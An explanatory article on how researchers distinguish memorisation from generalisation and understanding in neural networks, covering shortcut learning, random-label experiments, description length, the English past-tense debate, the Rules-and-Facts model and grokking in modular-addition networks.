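# Memorisation and understanding in the same learning system, and how to tell them apart

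## What it means to memorise, to generalise and to understand

A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When it answers a question correctly, it may have stored the answer when the same question appeared in its examples, or it may have learned some representation of how the subject works and derived the answer from that. The same program can do both, even on questions that look alike, so it is impossible to tell from a correct answer alone which it did. Researchers have devised many tests to distinguish the two, on systems ranging from tiny networks trained to add numbers to large language models, which produce the text in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

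Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and everything else. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as a list of 784 numbers, successive layers of arithmetic transform the list, and a probability for each label comes out. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The pictures and labels used for this are the training data. Test data are further examples that play no part in the adjustment. After training, only the weights remain, so any stored examples and any general rules are held in the same numbers.

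A child learning to multiply can find answers in three main ways. The first is memorisation, which means storing particular cases or answers, so that success depends on having met them. A child who knows the tables up to twelve by heart can recall that 7 × 8 is 56 without calculating. The second is to use a heuristic, a partial rule that works on a limited range of cases. Multiplying by ten by writing a zero on the end gives the right answer for whole numbers the child has never multiplied before, but it wrongly turns 2.5 into 2.50. The third is to use a structural model, an internal representation of the rules or relations of a subject, from which a learner can derive new answers. A child who sees that 13 × 14 counts the squares in a grid of 13 rows and 14 columns can cut the grid into 10 × 14 and 3 × 14, and add the two parts to get 182.

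Generalisation means giving correct answers on cases that were not in the training data, however the learner reaches them. The child generalises to 37 × 10 with the trick and to 13 × 14 with the grid. So a correct answer to a new question rules out simple recall of that answer, but it does not show that the learner used a structural model.

### What a test score leaves open

The usual way to test a trained network is to measure its accuracy on examples randomly held back from training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy experiment to show that this test can reveal little. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same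 arrangement, but when position no longer indicated the shape, its accuracy fell to chance. It had used a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

At least three rules fit those pictures: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures of the same kind would never show which rule the system had learned, because any coincidence in the training data is also in the test data. The same problem occurs in real applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia from X-ray scans at several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital very well, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

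Language models pose a further problem called contamination, in which test questions or answers appear in the training data. These models train on text gathered from the web, where published tests also circulate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, cites evidence that a single copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score.

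Generalisation can also be mistaken for memorisation. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later prints those digits may be reciting them, or it may be calculating them, as people expect a language model to do with simple mathematics. Word-for-word reproduction of training text is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks.

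### The random-label experiment

Classical statistical theory tied good performance on new data to limited flexibility. In this view, a system that could fit any pattern would fit chance details in its training data and do badly on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked whether the image-recognition networks of the day had such a limit. They trained a version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random labels, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled a truck, and kept everything else the same.

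The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data with both true and random labels, and training on the random labels took only slightly longer. On test photographs, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, a bigger network fitted about 95% of a million random labels.

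A network that generalises well on real photographs may still have the capacity to memorise them all, but having that capacity does not show that the network used it. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels corrupted. The networks still fitted every training label, right and wrong, and their accuracy on new photographs declined gradually as the share of wrong labels rose. They were learning the regularity that remained in the data while also memorising the wrong labels.

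Researchers still dispute why training on real data should favour the regularity. A popular answer is that the training procedure tends to find simple solutions among all those that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the new explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one model that training returns. They argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to success on new data.

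### Memorisation counted in bits

The minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression, makes the difference between a stored list and a rule more precise. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it.

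Write L(D) for the number of bits needed to list the data D outright, L(H) for the bits needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) for the bits needed to fill in whatever H leaves out or gets wrong. The hypothesis captures structure in the data if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Pure memorisation is the case with no saving, where the description grows in step with the number of examples.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 makes 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 give 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Specifying one of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so listing the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total reaches 113" fits in a line of code, a few hundred bits at most, and gets every answer right, so it needs no list of corrections.

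If someone overwrites 1,277 entries, a tenth of the table, with arbitrary numbers, the full list still takes 87,000 bits. The rule alone is short but wrong in 1,277 places. Correcting it by listing each exception's position in the table (13.6 bits) and value (6.8 bits) takes about 20.5 bits per exception, or 26,000 bits in all. Specifying the whole set of positions at once reduces the total to about 15,000 bits. With either method, the best description is the rule plus a memorised list of exceptions. Understanding arithmetic better would not shorten that list, so a learner is right to memorise it.

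One weakness of this account, as Grünwald points out, is that a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. This hardly matters when the choice is between 87,000 bits and a few hundred, but it matters a good deal for a network with millions of weights and no agreed way to encode them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring bits over the training run. It encodes each batch of labels using the predictions of the network trained on the earlier batches, so worse predictions take more bits. It then subtracts the bits the labels would take using the finished network's predictions. On two collections of small photographs, the difference had a correlation above 0.9 with the error on new data. This is encouraging, though two similar collections are limited evidence.

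Freeborn raises a different difficulty, which is that shortcuts also compress data. For example, "Stars stand at the top right or bottom left" is a short and accurate description of the training pictures. Saving bits is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a structural model, because the regularity must also hold when the circumstances change.

Bits give experimenters something to measure, because the probability a language model assigns to a text determines how many bits are needed to encode the text using the model. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built an artificial language of sixty words and six-word sentences. Encoding a sentence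 takes 35.44 bits with no knowledge of the language and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. If a model encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.93 bits, the further reduction must come from memory of particular sentences.

The two groups disagree about whether models memorise or generalise first. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, models memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise. Wang and colleagues saw loss on training sentences and on unseen sentences fall together from the start. Later, the larger models' loss on training sentences fell below the lowest achievable from knowing the grammar alone, while their loss on unseen sentences rose. A small, perfectly regular language may be quicker to generalise from than English, so both findings could be right for the text each group used.

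### Where the mixture sits

A system has a mixed profile when it relies on memorisation for some tasks or items and on a structural model for others. Which one it relies on can vary by subject. For example, a language model has to store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because nothing about France implies it, but the same model might have a general procedure for adding numbers.

A system can also memorise some items within a subject and generalise to others. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition with 35% of the training answers wrong. One network reproduced the wrong answers and still scored close to 100% on sums that were not in its training data. It used different neurons, the network's basic computing units, for memorising the wrong answers and for applying the rule. Removing the first group stopped it reproducing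 the wrong answers but left it able to apply the rule, and removing the second had the opposite effect. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, similarly finds that a single image-generating model produces both copies of training pictures and new pictures, and that the share of copies falls as the training set grows.

Memorisation and generalisation are hardest to tell apart when both contribute to the same answer. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) used the table modulo 113 and made 80% of the training answers wrong. The network's answers to new sums were so badly corrupted that an ordinary test would have found little sign of the rule. They then treated each neuron's weights as a sum of waves and kept only the strongest wave. The resulting network got nearly every new sum right. The rule had been contributing to each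 answer, but the memorised errors had masked it. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked much less well than it had for Doshi and colleagues, because the same neurons carried both the rule and the memorised errors.

### Behavioural and internal tests

Behavioural tests vary the questions and record the answers. For example, a teacher who suspects that pupils have memorised last year's exam paper might set the same problems with new numbers. These are called altered items, which are questions changed so that a remembered answer is wrong but the same method still works. A lower score points to memorisation, provided the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

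Three terms recur in internal tests, which examine the network or change it. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, experimenters need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activity or the weights that reveals what the behaviour depends on. Doshi and colleagues intervened by removing neurons.

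Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit found this way may be only one of several doing the same job, and that the method takes much more work as networks grow. It also requires access to the network's internals, which users of commercial models often do not have.

Philosophers disagree about what "understanding" requires. A minimal definition, close to Freeborn's account, is enough to describe the cases. A system understands a subject, or part of one, to the extent that its answers about it come from a structural model. This doesn't require consciousness or the ability to explain. For example, a network that holds the addition rule and 1,277 stored exceptions understands addition modulo 113, but it can only remember the exceptions, because no rule produced them.

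## Rules with exceptions: past-tense verbs and a mathematical model

The English past tense has a rule and a list of exceptions, like an addition table with some overwritten entries. Most verbs add "-ed", so anyone who knows the rule can form "jumped" without having heard it. Nothing about "go" predicts "went", so speakers have to memorise it. Other irregular verbs are partly predictable. For example, "sleep", "keep" and "weep" follow the same pattern and become "slept", "kept" and "wept". Psychologists and linguists have argued since the 1980s about whether the rule and the exceptions need separate mechanisms in the mind.

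### The made-up-word test

Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, tested whether children knew the past-tense rule without testing their memory. Children aged four to seven saw a picture of a man swinging an object, and heard that he knew how to "rick" and had done the same thing yesterday. They then had to complete the sentence "Yesterday he ...". Nobody had heard the past tense of "rick" before, so a child who answered "ricked" could not be recalling it. Seventy-three percent of the children gave that answer.

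The same percentage gave "melted" for the real verb "melt", but only 33% gave "motted" for the made-up verb "mot", which takes the same ending. Nouns showed a similar gap: 91% of the children could form "glasses", and 36% could form "tasses" from the made-up "tass". A test using only real words would have credited the children with endings that most of them could not yet apply to new words. The score on "mot" may also have been low because a verb ending in "t" already sounds a bit like a past tense. Most of the wrong answers left the verb unchanged.

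Adults took the same test, and 75% turned "gling" into "glang" or "glung", following the pattern of "sang" and "clung". Almost all the children who inflected it said "glinged". People can therefore extend both regular and irregular patterns to new words. Berko took correct answers on made-up words as evidence that children unconsciously know a rule. That doesn't quite follow, because a speaker might also find the answer by comparing the new word with similar words in memory.

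Children's mistakes with real verbs are the other classic evidence. A child often says "went" correctly at first, later says "goed" some of the time, and eventually returns to "went". Few children can have learned "goed" by imitation. Kuczaj (1977) studied these errors, which include "hitted" and "putted", and found that younger children mostly add "-ed" to the basic verb, as in "goed", while older ones more often add it to a past tense, as in "wented".

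### Two mechanisms or one network

Steven Pinker and colleagues defended the traditional account, in which the mind has a memory for irregular forms and a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. Finding "went" in memory blocks the rule. If a child's memory of "went" is still weak, the child sometimes fails to retrieve it, applies the rule, and says "goed".

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a neural network that produced similar behaviour with no separate rule. It represented a verb as a pattern over 460 input units, each standing for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. Another 460 units represented the past tense, with 211,600 weights connecting each input unit to each output unit. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, they added 410 more verbs, 334 of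 them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes.

The network did well on the first ten verbs. When the new verbs were added, it began to favour forms like "goed" for irregular verbs it had previously got right, then recovered gradually over the rest of training. This happened because all the verbs shared the same weights. The many regular verbs pushed the weights towards "-ed", and further training was needed to restore the exceptions. The network favoured forms like "goed" early on, and forms like "wented" increased later, as Kuczaj had found in children.

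Rumelhart and McClelland then gave the network 86 verbs it had never seen. Its clear responses included the correct past tense for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. Among its responses to the irregular verbs were "wept" and "clung", but also "weeped" and "clinged". Some of its errors were unlike anything a person would say, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". The network used the same calculation to produce "jumped" and "went", and Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule may describe what speakers do without existing anywhere in their heads as a rule.

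Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, raised eight objections, arguing among other things that the network could not represent some words, could learn rules that no human language has, and failed to master the English past tense. They also rejected the model's explanation of errors like "goed". The network began making these errors when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added hundreds of mostly regular verbs, which the two had acknowledged exaggerated the change in a child's vocabulary. Later records of children's speech also counted against the explanation. Children made such errors at a low and fairly steady rate for years, with no sign that the rate depended on the proportion of regular verbs they heard.

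Experiments with adults further supported the two-mechanism account. People readily accept "splung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "spling", which resembles real irregular verbs, but they do not accept "nust" for "nist". Adding "-ed" does not seem to require any such resemblance, since people add it as willingly to the odd-sounding "ploamph" as to "plip". These results would be expected if people used their memory of similar words for irregular verbs and a general rule for the rest. Rumelhart and McClelland's network relied on similarity for both regular and irregular verbs.

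McClelland and Patterson (2002) replied that a true rule should apply to any verb regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency, and that children should acquire it suddenly. They read the evidence as showing that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that its use is sensitive to both sound and meaning, as would be expected if a network produced it. Verbs like "slept" are also hard to explain if rules and memory are strictly separate, because they are exceptions that still end in "t" or "d" like regular verbs. A single network can use what they share with the regular pattern, whereas a separate memory would have to store it again. Twenty-five years on, Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) thought it unclear who had won.

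### What later networks add

Some of Pinker and Prince's objections turned out to apply only to the 1986 design. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a more modern network on the English past tense. It handled both regular and irregular verbs in its training data and generalised to new verbs, without any built-in knowledge of speech sounds. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that it overcame many, but not all, of the objections.

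A network can get verbs right without generalising as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares networks with 107 native Spanish speakers, who saw two forms of a made-up verb and had to supply a third. The networks learned an irregular pattern of Spanish verbs, but none extended it as the speakers did.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model GPT-J generalises to new words. They gave it made-up adjectives and measured whether it preferred to turn them into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They also fitted two simpler programs to the relevant words in GPT-J's training text. One learned rules, and the other compared each new word with stored examples. For adjectives ending in "-able" or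 "-ish", where English is very regular, both programs matched GPT-J equally well, so its regular behaviour was not evidence that it had learned a rule.

The programs' predictions differed on less regular endings. For the made-up adjective "pepulative", the rule program chose "-ity", while GPT-J preferred "-ness". The program that used stored examples also chose "-ness" when it took word frequency into account, partly because "manipulativeness" is much more common in the training text than "manipulativity". On adjectives ending in "-ous", that program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time, against 66% for the better rule program. On "-ive" the figures were 69% and 66%, which was not a statistically significant difference. These small margins are weak evidence against rules. Hofmann and colleagues also found that the frequency of individual words affected GPT-J's preferences even for regular endings,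 which would not happen if GPT-J used a rule that ignored individual words.

If GPT-J does work by analogy, it generalises to new words by using its memory of old ones, which the made-up-word test can't detect.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

Verbs are too untidy for anyone to calculate the best a learner could do on the rule and the exceptions together. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) instead used a problem simple enough for this calculation. Each training example is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The rule uses a hidden list of d weights. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. Geometrically, the rule divides the space of inputs along a flat boundary, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

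Each example gets its label from the rule with probability 1 − ε and from a coin toss with probability ε. The coin-toss examples are the "facts", which a learner can only memorise. If ε = 0.1, a tenth of the examples are facts. Half of the coin tosses agree with the rule, so about 5% of the labels contradict it. The learner does not know the hidden weights or which examples are facts.

After training, the learner gets two scores:

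- The memorisation error, E_mem, is the fraction of the facts in the training data that it labels wrongly.
- The generalisation error, E_gen, is the probability that it labels a new input differently from the rule.

Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. A fact and a labelling mistake look the same to the learner and differ only in how the experimenter scores them. Earlier theoretical work mostly examined whether a network could fit wrong labels, as in the random-label experiment, without getting worse at new cases. In this model, forgetting the odd labels also counts as a failure.

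The learners all choose their weights by minimising

(total error on the training labels) + (λ/2) × (size of the weights).

The second term is called regularisation. When λ is close to zero, the learner fits as many labels as it can. A larger λ keeps the weights small, so the learner tends not to fit labels that go against the general pattern. This often helps it learn the rule better, but it memorises fewer of the facts.

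The simplest learner is the perceptron, a network with one layer of weights that has the same form as the rule. If it found the hidden weights exactly, E_gen would be zero, but it would get half the facts wrong, because the coin tosses were independent of those weights. It has only one flat boundary, so it can't fit a fact on the wrong side without moving that boundary, which also changes its answers to new inputs.

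Farné and colleagues calculated what happens for ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per input number, in the limit of very large d. With so little data, even an ideal learner that knew how the labels arose would have an E_gen of 0.2008. They compared the perceptron with a more flexible learner, the ReLU kernel, using two common measures of training error. The square loss penalises any distance between the output and the label, while the hinge loss penalises only outputs that are wrong or too close to the boundary. These are the lowest values of E_gen that each learner reached when λ was tuned for the rule alone:

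| Learner | Square loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.2084 | 0.2094 |
| ReLU kernel | 0.2084 | 0.2031 |
| Best possible | 0.2008 | 0.2008 |

The perceptron is therefore nearly as good as possible at learning the rule. It can also memorise every fact in this setting if it uses the hinge loss and λ is close to zero. According to the paper's formula, it could do so with up to about 3.8 examples per weight. But no value of λ makes its errors on the rule and on the facts both reasonably low.

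### Why spare capacity helps

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel learner compares a new input with every training example, multiplies each similarity by a weight it has learned for that example, and adds the results. With the ReLU kernel, the learner gives the same answers as an infinitely wide network whose first layer of weights is random and fixed. Each unit in that network passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has far more adjustable weights than it needs for the rule.

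Let ρ be the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 for an input compared with itself. Two different random inputs with very many numbers almost always have an overlap close to 0. Only the behaviour of K near these two values matters, and two numbers describe it:

μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, μ₁, comes from the slope of K at zero overlap. It determines how strongly each training example influences the answers to other inputs, and the learner learns the rule by adding up many of these small influences. The second, μ⋆, measures how far K rises at ρ = 1 above a straight line drawn from ρ = 0. This extra similarity matters only when the same input returns, so the learner can use it to store a label with almost no effect on its answers to new inputs.

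For the perceptron, K is a straight line, so μ₁ = 1 and μ⋆ = 0, and there is no separate capacity for memorising facts. For the ReLU kernel, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ⋆ is about 0.30. Any kernel with μ⋆ above zero recalls all the facts, however many there are, when λ is close enough to zero.

Perfect recall does not guarantee that the learner has also found the rule as well as it could. For the square loss, Farné and colleagues derived the value of λ that gives the lowest E_gen:

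λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²,

or zero if this is negative. When ε = 0.1, the expression in the large brackets is about 0.94, so the best λ and μ⋆² together make 0.94 × μ₁². The perceptron has no μ⋆, so the whole amount has to come from λ, and the facts suffer. The ReLU kernel needs a total of 0.235 and has 0.091 from μ⋆², which leaves a λ of 0.144. It too loses some facts at this setting. A kernel with μ⋆² equal to 0.94 × μ₁² needs no regularisation at all, and it reaches the same E_gen of 0.2084 while recalling every fact. If μ⋆ is larger still, recall stays perfect but the rule suffers.

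These three learners differ greatly in how much they remember, but an ordinary test would not show this, because all three would get the same score on new cases.

With the hinge loss, the ReLU kernel comes closer to the best possible score on the rule, and it can fit nearly all the facts while E_gen remains low. But every kernel that recalls all the facts has a higher E_gen than the best kernel does when λ is tuned for the rule alone. The facts also slow learning. With the square loss and plenty of data, halving E_gen takes about four times as many examples, while an ideal learner would need only twice as many. It is not known whether any network can learn the rule at that faster rate and still recall the facts.

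### Cats, dogs and automobiles

The theory assumes that the network's first layer stays fixed, but real networks adjust all their layers. Farné and colleagues therefore tried a version of the task with photographs from CIFAR-10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. The facts were pictures of automobiles with random labels, which made up 1,228 of the 6,144 training pictures. They trained networks with two and four layers, froze everything except the final weights, and refitted those with different values of λ.

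With random, untrained layers, the setting that did best on new cats and dogs gave the wrong label for a substantial fraction of the automobiles. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but left some of the trade-off between them. In the four-layer network, the setting with the fewest errors on new cats and dogs also gave the right label for every automobile. The experiment does not establish that the number of layers was the cause, since the networks differed in other ways.

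The photographs also made it easier for a network to separate the facts from the rule, because an automobile looks nothing like a cat or a dog. In the mathematical model, facts and rule-following examples look alike, as do many regular and irregular verbs ("blink" becomes "blinked", but "drink" becomes "drank").

Real exceptions also differ from coin tosses. "Slept" and "kept" share a pattern, and people hear "went" thousands of times, whereas each fact in the model is unrelated to the others and appears once. On real pictures, μ₁ and μ⋆ also don't fully describe a kernel, since kernels with the same two values gave different results.

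The model supports Rumelhart and McClelland's general claim that a single network, trained by a single procedure, can learn a rule and its exceptions. But the successful network has one component that carries the rule and another that stores the facts, which is fairly close to what Pinker and Prince had in mind. They had allowed that a network might implement the rules. Whether such a system has one mechanism or two depends partly on whether we describe the whole network or its components.

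### Why rare cases have to be memorised

In the Rules-and-Facts model, remembering a fact never helps with a new case. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that with real data it often does. Feldman counts a training example as memorised if the learner labels it correctly after training on it, but would be unlikely to do so after training on the same data without it. A picture of an unusual breed of cat might count, but an ordinary cat picture does not, because the learner could label it correctly from the other cat pictures.

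The argument starts from the observation that many data sets have a long tail, meaning that they contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Suppose a tenth of all pictures belong to 1,000 rare kinds, each making up one picture in 10,000. In a random training set of 10,000 pictures, about 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and together they will account for about 3.7% of future pictures. A learner that fits the label of each single example can use that label when another picture of the same kind turns up, while a learner that ignores single examples has to guess. If there are two equally likely labels, those guesses will get about 1.8% of all future pictures wrong.

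The learner can't memorise the useful examples and ignore the mistakes. The survey *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a mislabelled example and the only example of a rare kind look the same during training. If most of the odd examples are correct, the best policy is to fit them all, including some whose labels are wrong. This is one reason a network that generalises well might also store labels that seem useless.

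The theory has some experimental support. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Zhang confirmed it for image classification, and Zheng and Jiang confirmed it for language tasks in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). The 2025 survey cautions that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. In the illustration, the benefit would vanish if half the labels on the rare pictures were wrong. The survey also cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

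Feldman's definition also differs from the everyday idea of memorising, in which a stored answer helps only with the question it came with. A single picture of a rare breed can help a network recognise the next one, just as a stored "manipulativeness" may have helped GPT-J with "pepulative". Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, go further and argue that a model can combine what it has memorised from separate rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen.

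## A small network that learns modular addition

Hofmann and colleagues had to infer from GPT-J's answers how it forms new nouns. Researchers have worked out the rule that much smaller networks use for modular addition from the networks' weights, and have tracked how it developed during training.

### A delayed jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of tables, such as the table for addition modulo 97. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 400,000 weights. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network could learn what a number meant only from the sums it appeared in.

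In Power and colleagues' main example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training answers right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy there then climbed, and was close to perfect after nearly a million. They called this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

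The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. On one table, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on training entries and on new entries rose more or less together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the sums modulo 97 for training because larger shares remove the delay. On some tables, the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even when trained on 95% of the entries.

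### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It generalised to the rest after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They then analysed the trained network and found that it turns numbers into angles.

On a clock with 113 hours, each number is an angle, and adding two numbers means turning the hand through one angle and then the other. A total above 113 wraps round by itself. The network uses several such clocks with hands that move at different speeds. On a clock with frequency k, the hand moves k/113 of a full turn for every 1 added to the number, so the number a has the angle

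wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 100 moves the hand through 14 × 100/113 = 12.389 turns. Whole turns make no difference, which leaves 0.389 of a turn, or 140.2°. In the same way, 50 leaves the hand at 70.1°. The two angles add up to 210.3°, which is also the angle for 37.

The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself. It combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

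cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Here that gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is 1 when the angle for c matches the angle for the sum. One frequency is not enough to pick out the answer safely. At frequency 14, the right answer 37 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because adding 8 to a number takes the hand almost exactly back to where it started. At frequency 35, however, 45 scores −0.990. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies:

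| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The answer 53 scores 2.6, and no other wrong answer scores better. The table weights the five frequencies equally, but the real network weights some more than others.

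To test whether the wave patterns in the weights affected the answers, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output. The answers got markedly worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, but improved when they deleted everything except those five, which cut the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used the same method with its own set of three or four frequencies.

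This is a structural model by the definition used so far, because the circle has the same structure as the arithmetic and gives the answer to every sum, including those not in the training data. It is also very different from adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total reaches 113.

### The rule forms before the score improves

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how far the network already relied on them. They used two measures:

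- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the rule becomes able to give the answers by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the five frequencies are missing and everything else remains. It is low if the network can answer those sums from memory.

During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was getting the training sums right without the rule, so it was memorising them.

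Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary scores hardly moved. The network still answered the training sums correctly and failed on new ones. But restricted loss had begun to fall. Excluded loss was rising, which means even the answers to the training sums increasingly depended on the rule. The loss on new sums dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised part faded.

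Before then, the rule did little for new sums because the memorised part also produced output for them, and that output was noise. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump comes once the general method is strong enough to compete with the memorised one. A low score on new questions is therefore weak evidence that a network has no rule.

Both measures need the final network's frequencies, so researchers can use them to explain a jump afterwards but not to forecast it. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when a jump will happen.

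*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) looked for the rule even earlier, in networks that had only just memorised their training sums modulo 97 and got essentially no new sums right. For each neuron, Swaroop found the strongest wave in the weights and replaced the weights with a perfect wave of the same frequency and starting point. The tidied network got 85% of new sums right. In another test, where 30% of the training answers were wrong, the fully trained network got 0.40% of new sums right and its tidied version got 95.8%.

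Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens a method the network already has. But some of the tidied networks' accuracy comes from the tidying itself. When Swaroop kept the wave heights and other constants that the networks had learned by the time they had just memorised their training data, accuracy was only 37–63%, depending on the share of wrong answers. Tidying cannot create the rule from nothing, because random weights treated in the same way score no better than guessing. It can also miss a rule that the network has learned. One variant of the network, whose neurons used a different function, got 99.6% of new sums right, but its tidied version got 0.8%.

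### Why the rule wins, and when it loses

A network can keep changing after it answers every training sum correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the λ term in the Rules-and-Facts model. The error on the training answers keeps falling after every answer is right, because the network can still become more confident. More confidence usually requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. If two circuits both get the training sums right, training tends to strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

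A memorising circuit has to store something for each new training sum, so its weights must grow with the training set. A circuit that computes the rule can handle new sums without larger weights, just as one line of code could replace the 87,000-bit table. The rule is therefore more efficient once there is enough data, but the network memorises first because the rule takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with one circuit of each kind. The delay before the rule took over disappeared when the rule was as quick to learn as the memorised answers, and the rule never took over when it was less efficient than memorisation.

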